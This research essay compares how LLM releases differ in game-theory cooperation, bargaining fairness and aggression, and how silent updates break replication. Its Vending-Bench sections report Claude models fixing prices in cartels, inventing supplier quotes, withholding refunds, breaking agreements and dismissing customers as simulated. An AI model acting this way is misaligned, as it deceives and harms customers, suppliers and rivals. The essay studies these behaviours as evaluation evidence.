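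Anthropic is different here too: for its two steps, predicting the new model's rate from its predecessor's is off by only 1.5 points, while predicting it from the group average is off by 17.8. For the eight steps at OpenAI and Google, the predecessor's rate is off by 22.8 points and the group average by 20.4, so a buyer would have predicted slightly better by ignoring which company made the model. Two steps, both from version 4.5 to 4.6, are too few to show that Anthropic's models will stay this predictable.

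### Repeated runs of the same model

The variation that the company doesn't explain could come from real differences between models or from chance. In Affonso's figures, the spread of results between trials suggests that chance accounts for only about 6% of the variance among the frontier models and less than 1% among the small ones. But this only estimates what would happen in a second run, whereas Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the same test repeatedly in *GT-HARMBENCH*.

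Their benchmark turns AI risks into 1,535 short stories, each with the structure of a simple two-player game. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote the stories. In one, two rival defense ministers each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. A model answers once in each role without knowing the other answer. For the 490 stories that are prisoner's dilemmas, its score is the share in which both answers are cooperative. This makes the differences between models look larger than they are in individual choices, since a model that cooperates in 70% of its choices could score as low as 40%.

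Cobben and colleagues ran 13 of their 15 models five times each on 278 of the stories. The overall score varied little between runs, with an average standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. On average, 92% of a model's five results for a story matched its most common result. For the prisoner's dilemma alone, the runs used only 50 of the 490 stories, and the standard deviation ranged from 0 points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8 for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini. These standard deviations should be about a third as large over the full set.

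Differences between versions are larger than that. GPT-5.1 scored 44% in the prisoner's dilemma and GPT-5.2 scored 59%, a gap about five times the standard deviation we would expect from rerunning both models on the full set. In the stag hunt, where both players do best if they take a risk together but a player who takes it alone does worst, the score fell from 55% to 31%. Neither change is visible in the overall scores, which were 64% for GPT-5.1 and 63% for GPT-5.2.

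When the prompt and the game stay the same, most of the version differences in these studies are too large to be noise. But the differences of one or two points between Claude 4.5 and 4.6 are about what we would expect from two runs of the same model.

### How much the framing changes

Framing refers to whatever surrounds the payoffs in a prompt, such as whether they belong to a story or appear on their own. Researchers have studied its effect for years, but early tests were much smaller. One by Lorè and Heydari in 2023 covered five strategic situations.

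Cobben and colleagues gave the models the same games again without the stories, with only a table of payoffs and two options called Action A and Action B. These are the percentages of prisoner's dilemmas in which both answers were cooperative:

| Model | With a story | Payoffs only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 79 | 29 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66 | 0 |
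| GPT-5 Nano | 49 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 | no result |

Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro before the second test.

The developer accounts for 84% of the variation among these nine models when the stories are included, a higher share than in any of Affonso's groups. When the models see only the payoff tables, all of them score zero except GPT-4o, the oldest, so there is almost no variation left to explain. The 15-point gap between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 also disappears. A researcher who used only the tables would conclude that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini all play identically.

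Even a smaller change in framing can alter the measured differences between models, because it affects some models much more than others. When Cobben and colleagues kept the stories and added the payoffs as numbers, scores in the prisoner's dilemma and the game of chicken fell by 10.6 points on average across 14 models. Scores for the GPT-5 models and Gemini 3 Flash, among others, fell by 15 to 30 points, while those for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o barely changed. The measured difference between GPT-4o and its successors therefore depends partly on whether the prompt includes numbers.

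The stories may also measure something besides cooperation. In one, a psychiatrist running a drug trial can explain every risk to patients or pressure them to sign up quickly. Defecting means pressuring the patients, which harms people who are not players in the game. A model might refuse to defect because it gives weight to the other psychiatrist's payoff, or because it learned in post-training to avoid harming people. Companies have put a lot of effort into training models to avoid harm, which could explain why the developer's share is so high with the stories but not with bare payoffs.

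The developer's share isn't high in every kind of story either. In the stag hunt stories, it is only 16% for the same nine models, below the 25% expected by chance.

Affonso's prompts also contained bare payoffs, yet Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in the first round of every cooperation game it played. This is probably because his games lasted ten rounds, so cooperating early could increase its payoffs in later rounds. Repeating a game can thus take the same model from never cooperating to always cooperating at the start, which is a bigger change than any between two versions.

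Even the ranking of the companies differs between studies. With Cobben and colleagues' stories, GPT-5 Mini scored 66% and Gemini 3 Flash 18%. In Affonso's games, GPT-5 Mini cooperated in 6.3% of decisions and Gemini 3 Flash in 56.8%. Taken alone, the two studies could lead to opposite conclusions about which company makes the more cooperative small model.

Prompt wording also matters when models write complete strategies. Zúñiga Bolívar tested three prompts on the same model. In runs that started from a balanced population without noise, GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies took over 45% of the time with one prompt and 70% with another. With the Default prompt, the rates for all four of his models were between 42% and 53%. The 25-point difference between the two prompts was more than twice the 11-point range across models.

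### Why studies disagree about OpenAI

OpenAI's models come last in one study, first in another and close to pure defection in a third. They come last in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), where groups of 12 copies of one model played a donor game.

Each player starts with 10 units. In every round the players form random pairs, and one member of each pair can give units to the other, who receives double the amount. If a player gives away 5 of its 10 units, it has 5 left and its partner has 20, so the pair's total rises from 20 to 25. The receiver can never give anything back to the donor, because no two players meet twice. But donors see how their partner has behaved toward others, so a generous player may receive gifts from later partners.

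After 12 rounds, the six richest players go on to the next generation. Six new players replace the rest and read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continues for ten generations. The players don't know how many rounds there are, so they can't plan to stop donating in the last one.

Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended up with the most units on average, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Claude's players developed increasingly elaborate ways to punish players who kept everything, and did even better when they could spend their own units to reduce another player's. GPT-4o's players became less trusting from one generation to the next. Results also varied between runs of the same model, depending on the strategies it happened to write at the start. Small chance differences can grow over ten generations, so reruns of this kind of experiment may differ more than reruns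 of the single choices that Cobben and colleagues studied.

Zúñiga Bolívar pointed out that GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of his four models, the reverse of OpenAI's position in the donor game. He suggests that cooperation depends on a model's generation and not only on its company. That may be true, but the two experiments differ in their games and in how they measure cooperation, as well as in the models they tested. Other results for OpenAI's models show how much each of these can matter:

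| Model | Test | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Donor game (Vallinder and Hughes) | Average units | Lowest of three models |
| GPT-4o | Written strategies for the prisoner's dilemma (Willis and colleagues) | Cooperation between neutral strategies | 99% |
| GPT-4o | Prisoner's dilemma, one round (Li and Shirado) | Single choices | 95% |
| GPT-4o | Prisoner's dilemma, one round, payoffs only (Cobben and colleagues) | Both answers cooperative | 29% |
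| GPT-5 Mini | Prisoner's dilemma, one round, with a story (Cobben and colleagues) | Both answers cooperative | 66% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Mostly ten-round games (Affonso) | Decisions in all rounds | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Evolving populations (Zúñiga Bolívar) | Runs in which cooperative strategies took over | 45–70% |

GPT-4o produced both extremes under the same version name. Its neutral strategies cooperated almost constantly in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the same two players keep meeting, but it scored low in the donor game, where a player has to judge strangers by their reputations. A model can be good at the first task and bad at the second, so the low score may reflect poor strategy as much as unwillingness to give.

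The prompt affects cooperation even within the one-round prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o cooperated in 95% of Li and Shirado's trials but in about half of its individual choices when Cobben and colleagues showed it only the payoffs. The two teams may also have used different snapshots of GPT-4o.

The effect of the measure is clearest in Zúñiga Bolívar's own experiment, where the same strategies lead to opposite rankings for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. With the Default prompt, it ranked first of the four models in the share of runs in which cooperative strategies took over, but last in how often its neutral strategies cooperated with one another.

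To isolate the effect of a release, a comparison must keep the game and the measure the same. Affonso's comparison of OpenAI's Mini models does this, and their cooperation rates fell steeply. His study did not include GPT-5.4 Mini, so nobody knows whether it would have continued or reversed the fall. GPT-5.4, the larger model of the same generation, cooperated 48.4% of the time, which makes a reversal plausible.

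### An experiment that would settle it

A better experiment would test several versions from each company with the same software, against the same opponents and with more than one framing. It could use one small and one large model from each of three generations at four companies, for a total of 24. Each model would play ten-round games against Affonso's 13 fixed programs, but not against other language models. The researchers would request exact snapshots and set the reasoning effort explicitly, so that they would not mistake a change in default settings for a change in the model's disposition.

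Each model would play with the payoffs alone, with a story alone, and with a story that includes the payoffs as numbers. Some stories should involve no harm to outsiders, so that cooperation can be separated from the avoidance of harm. Ten repetitions of every combination would make 9,360 games, which would cost about $1,400 at 15 cents each, roughly what Affonso paid for Claude Opus 4.6. Adding a set of single-round games would cost little more.

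The analysis would then estimate how much of the variation comes from the company, size, generation, framing and repeated runs, and check whether the companies' order depends on the framing. With four companies and 24 models, chance alone would attribute about 13% of the variation to the company. If the company's share were far above that and the companies kept the same order under every framing, that would be good evidence that training gives a company's models a common disposition. If the share were high but the order changed with the framing, as it did between Affonso's games and Cobben and colleagues' stories, the company's effect would hold only for a particular kind of prompt. A low share under every framing would suggest that each release has its own disposition, unless small models from different companies behaved alike.

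The study should also test prediction. Before running the newest generation, the researchers would publish two predictions for each model, one based on its company's two older models and one based on models of the same size from the other companies. The company's history is useful to a buyer only if the first prediction is more accurate.

With four companies, there are only four averages to compare, however many games each model plays, and one unusual company can dominate the result, as Anthropic does now. Adding several versions each from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba would help more than another thousand games with Claude. Affonso tested two models from DeepSeek and only one each from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba.

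## Whether fairness and aggression change along with cooperation

So far, the evidence on strategic disposition is mostly about cooperation. If a company's training gives a model one general attitude toward other players, a release that cooperates less than its predecessor should also divide money less evenly and treat its rivals more harshly. But cooperation, fairness and aggression could be separate habits that change at different times. In that case, a buyer who tested a new release only in the prisoner's dilemma would know little about how it bargains.

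### Dividing rupees

Researchers have compared chatbots with human players for some years, for example in *A Turing test of whether AI bots are behaviorally similar to humans* (Mei and colleagues, 2024). *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tested ten models, including enough versions from two companies to follow their models over time. The models received the instructions from a 2011 experiment by Andersen and colleagues, in which 916 people in villages in northeast India played the ultimatum game for 20 to 20,000 rupees. The largest sum equaled about 1,600 hours of local wages.

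Each model played the proposer in the ultimatum game and the dictator in the dictator game. Polachek and colleagues added a stake of 200,000 rupees and told the model that it already owned either nothing or 493 rupees. They asked for 150 answers in each condition, or about 300 per stake.

The paper labels two of its models GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, but the identifiers in its appendix belong to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The table uses the corrected names and gives the share of the money offered or given away, in percent:

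| Player | Offer at 20 rupees | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 | Average offer | Average gift as dictator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.5 | 38.9 | 38.7 | 28.1 | 10.1 | 24.9 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4 | 16.7 | 18.2 | 32.1 | 25.3 | 20.1 | 22.5 | 48.8 |
| GPT-4o | 35.4 | 35.5 | 37.3 | 28.1 | 37.4 | 34.7 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5 | 49.7 | 44.3 | 42.6 | 41.8 | 48.2 | 45.3 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.9 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
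| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.8 | 34.6 | 36.6 | 36.9 | 34.0 | 37.4 | 22.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 35.0 | 36.7 | 41.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22.8 | 37.0 | 7.8 | 13.5 | 12.9 | 18.8 | 3.3 |
| People (2011) | 24.2 | 17.4 | 14.4 | 12.1 | not tested | 19 | not tested |

Fairness in this game is no more stable from version to version than cooperation. Google's Pro models went from offering almost nothing to more than a third, and offers from OpenAI's models doubled between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

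GPT-5 looks like a better bargainer than GPT-4, but not a more generous one. GPT-4 gave away nearly half of the money in the dictator game, where the other player has no say, but offered less than a quarter in the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse. That pattern would be odd for either a fair player or a selfish one. At every stake, GPT-5 offered more in the ultimatum game than it gave in the dictator game, as a player worried about refusal would. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the average offer rose by 23 points while the average gift fell by 15. Google's models increased both their offers and their gifts.

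### Larger stakes

The share people offered fell by about 4.6 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the stakes. Most of the models showed no such trend. As dictator, GPT-5 gave 46% when the stake was 20 rupees, 13% when it was 2,000 and 47% when it was 200,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half at 200 rupees in all 300 answers, and exactly a fifth at 2,000.

Most experiments use a single stake, so whether they find a change in generosity between versions can depend on the sum used. GPT-5 gave 30 points less than GPT-4o at 2,000 rupees, but almost the same share at 200,000 rupees.

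Only Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a steadily smaller percentage as the stakes rose, and Polachek and colleagues suggest that it may take the value of the stakes into account. A simpler explanation is that it offered close to the minimum every time, about 1.2 rupees out of 20 and 2.6 out of 200. One rupee is 5% of 20 rupees but only 0.5% of 200, so the percentage would have fallen even if the stakes had little effect on how many rupees it offered.

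The 493 rupees of earlier wealth did not significantly change people's offers, but it lowered GPT-4's by about 15 points, GPT-4o's by 9 and GPT-5's by 4. OpenAI's newer models behaved more like people in this respect.

### Advice to offer as little as possible

All these figures are harder to interpret because the instructions include advice on how to play. Andersen and colleagues wanted to see how people respond to low offers, so they told proposers that a responder who cares about money should accept any positive amount, and that a proposer who expects this should offer the minimum. Polachek and colleagues kept this passage and wrote similar, shorter advice for the dictator game. An offer therefore reflects how closely a model follows the advice as well as how fair it is.

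How much some models give seems to depend strongly on the experiment. As dictator, DeepSeek R1 gave away almost nothing in this experiment but 27.6% in Li and Shirado's. GPT-4o gave nearly half in both.

The prompt also opens with an instruction to respond as if human, which conflicts with the advice. One of R1's printed chains of thought alternates between offering 1 rupee out of 20, which it describes as the amount the instructions favor, and 6 to 8 rupees, which it cites as what people offer, before settling on 5.

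In a second version of the ultimatum prompt, the researchers repeated the request to respond as a human just before the model's answer. According to their regression estimates, this roughly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's average offer, from 19% to about 40%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's offer fell to exactly 30% in all 1,500 answers. Opus therefore offered about half as much as Sonnet with the first prompt, but about a third more with the second.

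The differences between versions depend less on the prompt. With the second prompt, the estimated offers from OpenAI's models still rise, but by much less, from about 37% for GPT-4 to 40% for GPT-4o and 46% for GPT-5. Google's increase is almost the same as with the first prompt, from about 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 38% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The two Claude models are the clearest sign that fairness can differ within a single generation even when cooperation rates are similar. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 cooperated almost equally often in Affonso's games, yet Opus gave away 3% in the dictator game and Sonnet gave 41%. Perhaps Opus follows an experimenter's advice more closely. Even so, no one could have predicted the gap from the cooperation rates alone.

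### Offers, demands and trust

Affonso also ran the ultimatum game, giving the models rules that describe only how the game works. Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50%, and he reports that OpenAI's newest models offered less. In Polachek, Romano and Tonguc's experiment, GPT-5 offered more than any other model. These results may not conflict, because Affonso's "newest" models could be the smaller GPT-5 Mini and Nano. He doesn't publish offers for each model, so readers can't trace how offers changed from version to version.

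He also tested bargaining with the Nash demand game, in which two players simultaneously say how many of 100 tokens they want. If the demands total 100 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. Anthropic's models asked for 32 to 41 tokens, less than an even split.

Affonso concludes that cooperation and hard bargaining are unrelated, because demands stayed between 32 and 51 tokens whatever a model's cooperation rate. His evidence is limited. He writes that a model that cooperates 70% of the time does not demand less, but the demands he cites come from games between models. Only the 16 mostly small models played those games, and none of them cooperated more than 56.8% of the time. He gives no correlation coefficient. He also says that OpenAI's newest models demand more than Anthropic's, which would suggest some relation between low cooperation and high demands.

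Demands varied less than cooperation rates across the 16 models, with a range of 19 points compared with 55. Cooperation fell by 44 points between OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, so the change in their demands must have been much smaller.

Trust seems to follow cooperation more closely. On Affonso's index, which runs from 0 to 1, GPT-5 Nano has the lowest trust (0.03) and also the lowest cooperation rate, while Claude Opus 4.5 has the highest trust (0.66). Llama 3.3 70B is an exception. Its trust score of 0.59 is slightly above the average for Anthropic's models, but it is one of the least cooperative models.

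### Risking a collision

The game of chicken is a simple test of aggression. Two drivers race toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. A driver who goes straight wins if the other swerves, but if both go straight, they crash, which is the worst result for both. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player wants to back down if it expects the other to be aggressive.

Cobben and colleagues included 379 stories with this structure in the benchmark described earlier. A model scores when its two answers produce the highest total payoff. OpenAI's results barely changed between versions, with GPT-4o scoring 88%, GPT-5.1 89% and GPT-5.2 91%. In the prisoner's dilemma stories, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored 20 to 35 points below GPT-4o. The newer models were therefore much less cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma stories, but no more willing to risk disaster in these 379.

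Which company made a model also matters much less in these stories. Across the nine OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, the company accounts for 84% of the variation in the prisoner's dilemma but 11% in chicken, less than the 25% expected by chance. GPT-5 Nano, at 66%, causes most of the variation.

Across all 15 models, scores in the two games have a correlation of 0.49, but this depends heavily on Grok 4.1 Fast and two small Qwen models, which did badly at both. Without those three, the correlation is 0.11, so the scores are weak evidence of a common disposition.

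Affonso's results for risk support the same conclusion. His risk index is below 0.09 for 20 of the 25 models, so most releases are cautious, including many that rarely cooperate.

A cautious model isn't necessarily considerate of others, though, since it may swerve only to save itself. In many of Cobben and colleagues' stories, the total payoff is equally high whether one player backs down or both do, so a model can score well even if it goes straight in one of the two roles. Some of the stories involve military escalation, but each calls for a single decision, so they don't show whether a newer model would escalate further than its predecessor over the many moves of a long crisis.

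### A year of selling snacks

Vending-Bench, a simulation by Andon Labs, allows many more kinds of aggression. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The model orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. The main score is the average over five runs. In another version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing businesses and can email one another.

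The instructions encourage ruthlessness by telling the model to do whatever it takes to maximize its bank balance after a year. In the Arena test of Claude Opus 5, the goal was to make more money than the other models.

Andon Labs has tested one Claude release after another. The results for four of them look like this:

| Release | Price-fixing | Dealings with suppliers | Treatment of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
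| Opus 4.6 | Organized a cartel with all three rivals | Invented competing quotes and a promise of exclusivity | Charged desperate rivals a large markup |
| Opus 4.8 | In 4 of 12 runs | No deception found | No power-seeking found |
| Fable 5 | In 9 of 12 runs | Invented a competing quote | Planned to make a rival dependent on it |
| Opus 5 | Offered rivals discounts if they followed its prices | Invented competing offers | Broke 11 agreements |

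Opus 4.6 lied to suppliers to get better prices. Inc. reports that it told one supplier that other distributors were charging $0.50 to $0.80 for a bag of chips, although it had no such quotes. According to Claude World, it got a 40% discount by claiming to be a supplier's exclusive customer while buying from that supplier's competitors. It also withheld refunds from customers and later listed this among its successes of the year. Futurism adds that it sold KitKats and Snickers at a large markup to competitors who badly needed stock.

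Andon Labs saw deception and attempts to gain power over others in Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview too. But its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined cartels less often than earlier models, though it still did so, and that the company could find none of the earlier models' deceptive behavior in it.

The improvement didn't carry over to the next Claude model Andon Labs tested. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) appeared 12 days later and calls the new model a partial step back. Fable 5 lied to a supplier, claiming that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer so that it could dictate his prices. Fable isn't part of the Opus line, so this is not a clean comparison between a model and its successor.

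The counts are small. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Andon Labs ran 24 more trials in other business simulations to compare the two Claude models. The 9 of 12 and 4 of 12 in the table come from those trials. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more opportunities to collude. Andon Labs accounted for this and found that the share of emails about coordination was still more than twice as high for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.8.

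The latest results in the series are for Opus 5. It finished with a record average of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It also invented supplier bids and ignored complaints from customers who were due refunds. TechFeed reports that it broke agreements with rivals 11 times, compared with twice for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and once for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. In one case, Opus 5 waited a week before telling Kimi K3 that it had abandoned their agreement.

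To judge whether eleven broken agreements is a lot, we would need to know how many agreements each model made. A model that breaks 11 of 40 agreements is more reliable than one that makes only two and breaks both.

### Anthropic's own measurements

Anthropic also measures deception in its models and publishes the results in reports called system cards. Its findings for Opus 4.8 agree with those of Andon Labs. According to a summary by the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, the system card reports that the model was more honest than Opus 4.7, especially when acting as an agent. Other measures of everyday alignment were as good or better.

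Anthropic and Andon Labs reached different conclusions about Opus 5. According to TechFeed, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models. The model's overall score for misaligned behavior was 2.3, better than those of Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5. Andon Labs published its results five days later.

Both could be right. Anthropic uses a standard set of audit scenarios, while Vending-Bench gives a model a year in which it can profit from lying. A company could train a model not to deceive in the situations it audits without much changing how the model behaves in a competitive business. In that case, even deceptiveness would not be a single disposition.

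### A cartel is a form of cooperation

The total of these behaviors would not measure aggression, because some of them are cooperative. For two sellers, setting prices is a prisoner's dilemma in which keeping prices high is cooperating and undercutting the other is defecting. When both cooperate, they act as a cartel and their customers pay more.

By this standard, Fable 5 cooperated when it fixed prices and GPT-5.5 defected when it refused to take part, although most people would prefer GPT-5.5's conduct. Training models to be more cooperative might make them more likely to fix prices. The cartel that Opus 4.6 organized is consistent with its high cooperation rate in Affonso's games.

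Breaking a truce is a defection in both the matrix games and business. If Claude's cooperative disposition carried over from the games to business, we would expect more cartels but fewer broken agreements. Opus 5 doesn't seem to fit, since Opus 4.6 nearly always returned cooperation in Affonso's games. But Affonso did not test Opus 5, which might have defected more in those games as well.

Lying to suppliers has no close equivalent in a prisoner's dilemma between two players who don't communicate. A model could cooperate loyally with its competitors while being dishonest with all its suppliers.

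### Comparing the families

Few of the experiments tested both cooperation and fairness in the same models, but several tested models from the same generations. In the table, the cooperation figures in the first and third rows come from Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments with a 25% chance of ending after each round, and the rest come from Affonso. The ultimatum offers come from Polachek and colleagues' first prompt.

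| Change of generation | Cooperation rate, % | Ultimatum offer, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | 80 → 87 (Turbo to Mini) | 25 → 35 (Turbo to GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 50 → 6 (Mini) | 35 → 45 (full size) |
| Gemini 1.5 to 2.5 | 47 → 77 (Flash) | 1.5 → 37 (Pro) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 70 → 72 | not measured |

Cooperation and fairness rose together in Google's models and in the first of OpenAI's two version changes. In the second, cooperation fell sharply while offers in the ultimatum game kept rising.

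That second step is the best evidence for separate dispositions, but it compares small models with large ones, and GPT-5 may have cooperated far more than GPT-5 Mini did. The results Cobben and colleagues got with stories help a little, because they include larger models. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell by 35 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, so the decline was probably not confined to OpenAI's small models. Their results for chicken stayed level between the same two models, which is hard to explain if a single attitude toward other players determines behavior in both games.

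Anthropic's models should provide the most informative test because their cooperation rates were the most stable. If a single disposition determined cooperation, fairness and business conduct, the last two should have been stable too. Instead, business conduct improved markedly with Opus 4.8 and worsened again with Fable 5 and Opus 5. However, the stable cooperation rates Affonso reported are for versions 4.5 and 4.6, and most of the changes on Vending-Bench came later, so Claude's cooperation may have changed at the same time.

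The two series overlap only at the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. According to Claude World, both models played in the same Arena simulation, where Opus 4.6 organized the cartel and recruited rivals including Opus 4.5. So two models that cooperated at almost the same rate took different roles in the cartel. This is suggestive, but it would take many more simulations to show that Opus 4.5 would not have started a cartel itself.

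### Whether the tests are comparable

A defender of the single-disposition view could reply that a business simulation and a matrix game measure different things. Affonso's prompts let the model choose its own goal. Vending-Bench assigns a goal and tells the model to pursue it by any means, so it measures how far a model will go to achieve a goal someone else has set. On this view, a change in Vending-Bench results is not evidence that the underlying disposition has changed.

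This is a good reason not to read the Vending-Bench results as Claude's natural behavior. But the instruction to maximize money can't by itself explain why Opus 4.8 stopped lying to suppliers and Fable 5 started again. Some change between the models made them respond differently to much the same pressure. They may weigh honesty against instructions differently, and a company that wants an agent to negotiate for it would care about that as much as about the model's cooperation rate.

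Differences in business skill don't seem to explain the pattern either. Fable 5 was more ruthless than Opus 4.8 but finished behind both it and GPT-5.5 in the Arena. The Opus results alone might suggest that ruthlessness comes with commercial ability, since Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, while Opus 5 behaved badly and earned a record amount.

A more serious difficulty is that some models treat the simulation as unreal. Fable 5 wrote that it could reasonably skip a payment to customers because they were part of the simulation. A model that lies only to imaginary suppliers might deal honestly with real ones. According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs responds that nobody has established that models can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business. Treating the scenario as unreal seems to be rarer in short stories. Cobben and colleagues had another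 model, Claude Sonnet 5, read the reasoning of ten models for signs that they had recognized a test and changed their behavior to pass it. It found such signs in 0.34% of samples on average, and in at most 2% for any model.

Giving the same releases both kinds of test would settle the matter. Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.8 and 5 could play Affonso's ten-round games and then compete in the Arena, both with instructions to do whatever it takes and with instructions only to run the business. If the releases that break the most truces also defect the most in the matrix games, a single disposition probably accounts for both. If they break truces only when told to do whatever it takes, the releases differ in how they follow instructions.

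## Silent updates and experiments that no longer repeat

A company that tests a model's behavior before deploying it assumes the model won't change afterwards. When a developer releases a model under a new name, buyers at least know that something has changed. But a developer can also change the model behind an existing name, which can make both a buyer's tests and a researcher's published results out of date.

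### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known case involves arithmetic rather than games. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave OpenAI's models 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked whether each was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% with the March 2023 snapshot to 51.1% with the June snapshot, which is about as accurate as random guessing. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2% over the same period.

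Each snapshot was available under its own identifier, so only programs that used an alias could have switched from one to the other unnoticed.

Much of the fall in accuracy came from a change in how GPT-4 answered. When told to think step by step, the March version wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote about four, usually just "No". When Chen and colleagues left out that instruction, accuracy was 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, a gap of 9 points compared with 33 when the instruction was included.

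The first draft of the study had tested only primes and found an even larger fall in accuracy, from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a test with only primes can't distinguish skill from a habit of answering "prime". In their view, the March version nearly always guessed "prime", the June version nearly always guessed "composite", and neither could tell the difference. They saw evidence that the model's behavior had changed, but not that it had lost an ability.

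Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and the 84% comes from this expanded set. A model that always answered "prime" would score only 50% on it, so the March version must have been doing something more, though perhaps not much more. The composites were a random sample from 1,000 to 20,000, and about 67% of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. A model that answered "prime" except when the number was even or ended in 5 would get all the primes and 67% of the composites right, for a total of 84%.

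This doesn't prove that GPT-4 used such a rule. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March version's answers and found the reasoning mostly sound. But if a model tends to write "not divisible" at every step, its reasoning will look sound whenever the number is prime. For 4,323, which is divisible by 3, GPT-4 wrote that dividing by 3 leaves a remainder.

The argument about ability matters less for a strategic disposition, because if a model can still cooperate but has stopped doing so, its disposition has changed. The June version was also less likely to answer sensitive questions and opinion surveys, and these changes are closer to disposition than changes in arithmetic are.

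OpenAI conceded at the time that performance on some tasks might get worse even as most measures improved, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse, but thought the lack of release notes might matter more. He asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed every few months without documentation.

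### Three versions of GPT-3.5

The closest evidence from games also comes from dated snapshots. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2024) ran the same experiments on the March, June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo to check whether their results would hold after OpenAI's updates. They had predicted that cooperation would be equal across the three versions, but found that it differed.

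Phelps and Russell gave the model a role in each game. Some roles were altruistic ("a selfless philanthropist"), others cooperative, competitive or selfish. In the neutral condition, the prompt described a helpful assistant or a participant in an experiment, or gave no role. The model then played six rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a fixed program. They also varied details that shouldn't matter, such as the labels of the options and whether the prompt was in capital letters.

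The table shows how much the model's play depended on its partner. Each value is the model's odds of cooperating (the probability of cooperating divided by the probability of defecting) with a partner that always cooperates, divided by its odds with one that always defects. A value of 3 means the odds were three times as high with the cooperator, and 1 means the partner made no difference.

| Role | March 2023 | June 2023 | November 2023 |
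|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Cooperative | 4.1 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| Altruistic | 2.2 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Selfish | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Competitive | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The neutral condition comes closest to measuring the model's disposition, although every prompt told the model to earn as much money as possible. The three versions responded to their partners in much the same way in this condition, and the remaining differences could easily be due to chance. The model's behavior in the altruistic role changed far more. In June it still punished defectors when playing an altruist, but in November it cooperated at least 75% of the time whoever it faced.

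An update could therefore change how a business's agent plays when the business has assigned it a character, such as a tough but fair negotiator, even if the model's default play barely changes. Testing the model without the character would not reveal the change.

In the altruistic role, the November version gave away somewhat less in the dictator game than the June version, even though it had become more forgiving in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation and generosity can apparently change in different directions between two snapshots of one model, as they do between releases.

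Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*, tested the June and November snapshots and a later one from January 2024. Their benchmark, GAMA-Bench, has ten copies of a model play eight games with one another and scores the play from 0 to 100. The three snapshots' overall scores were almost the same, at 42.7, 45.1 and 44.4.

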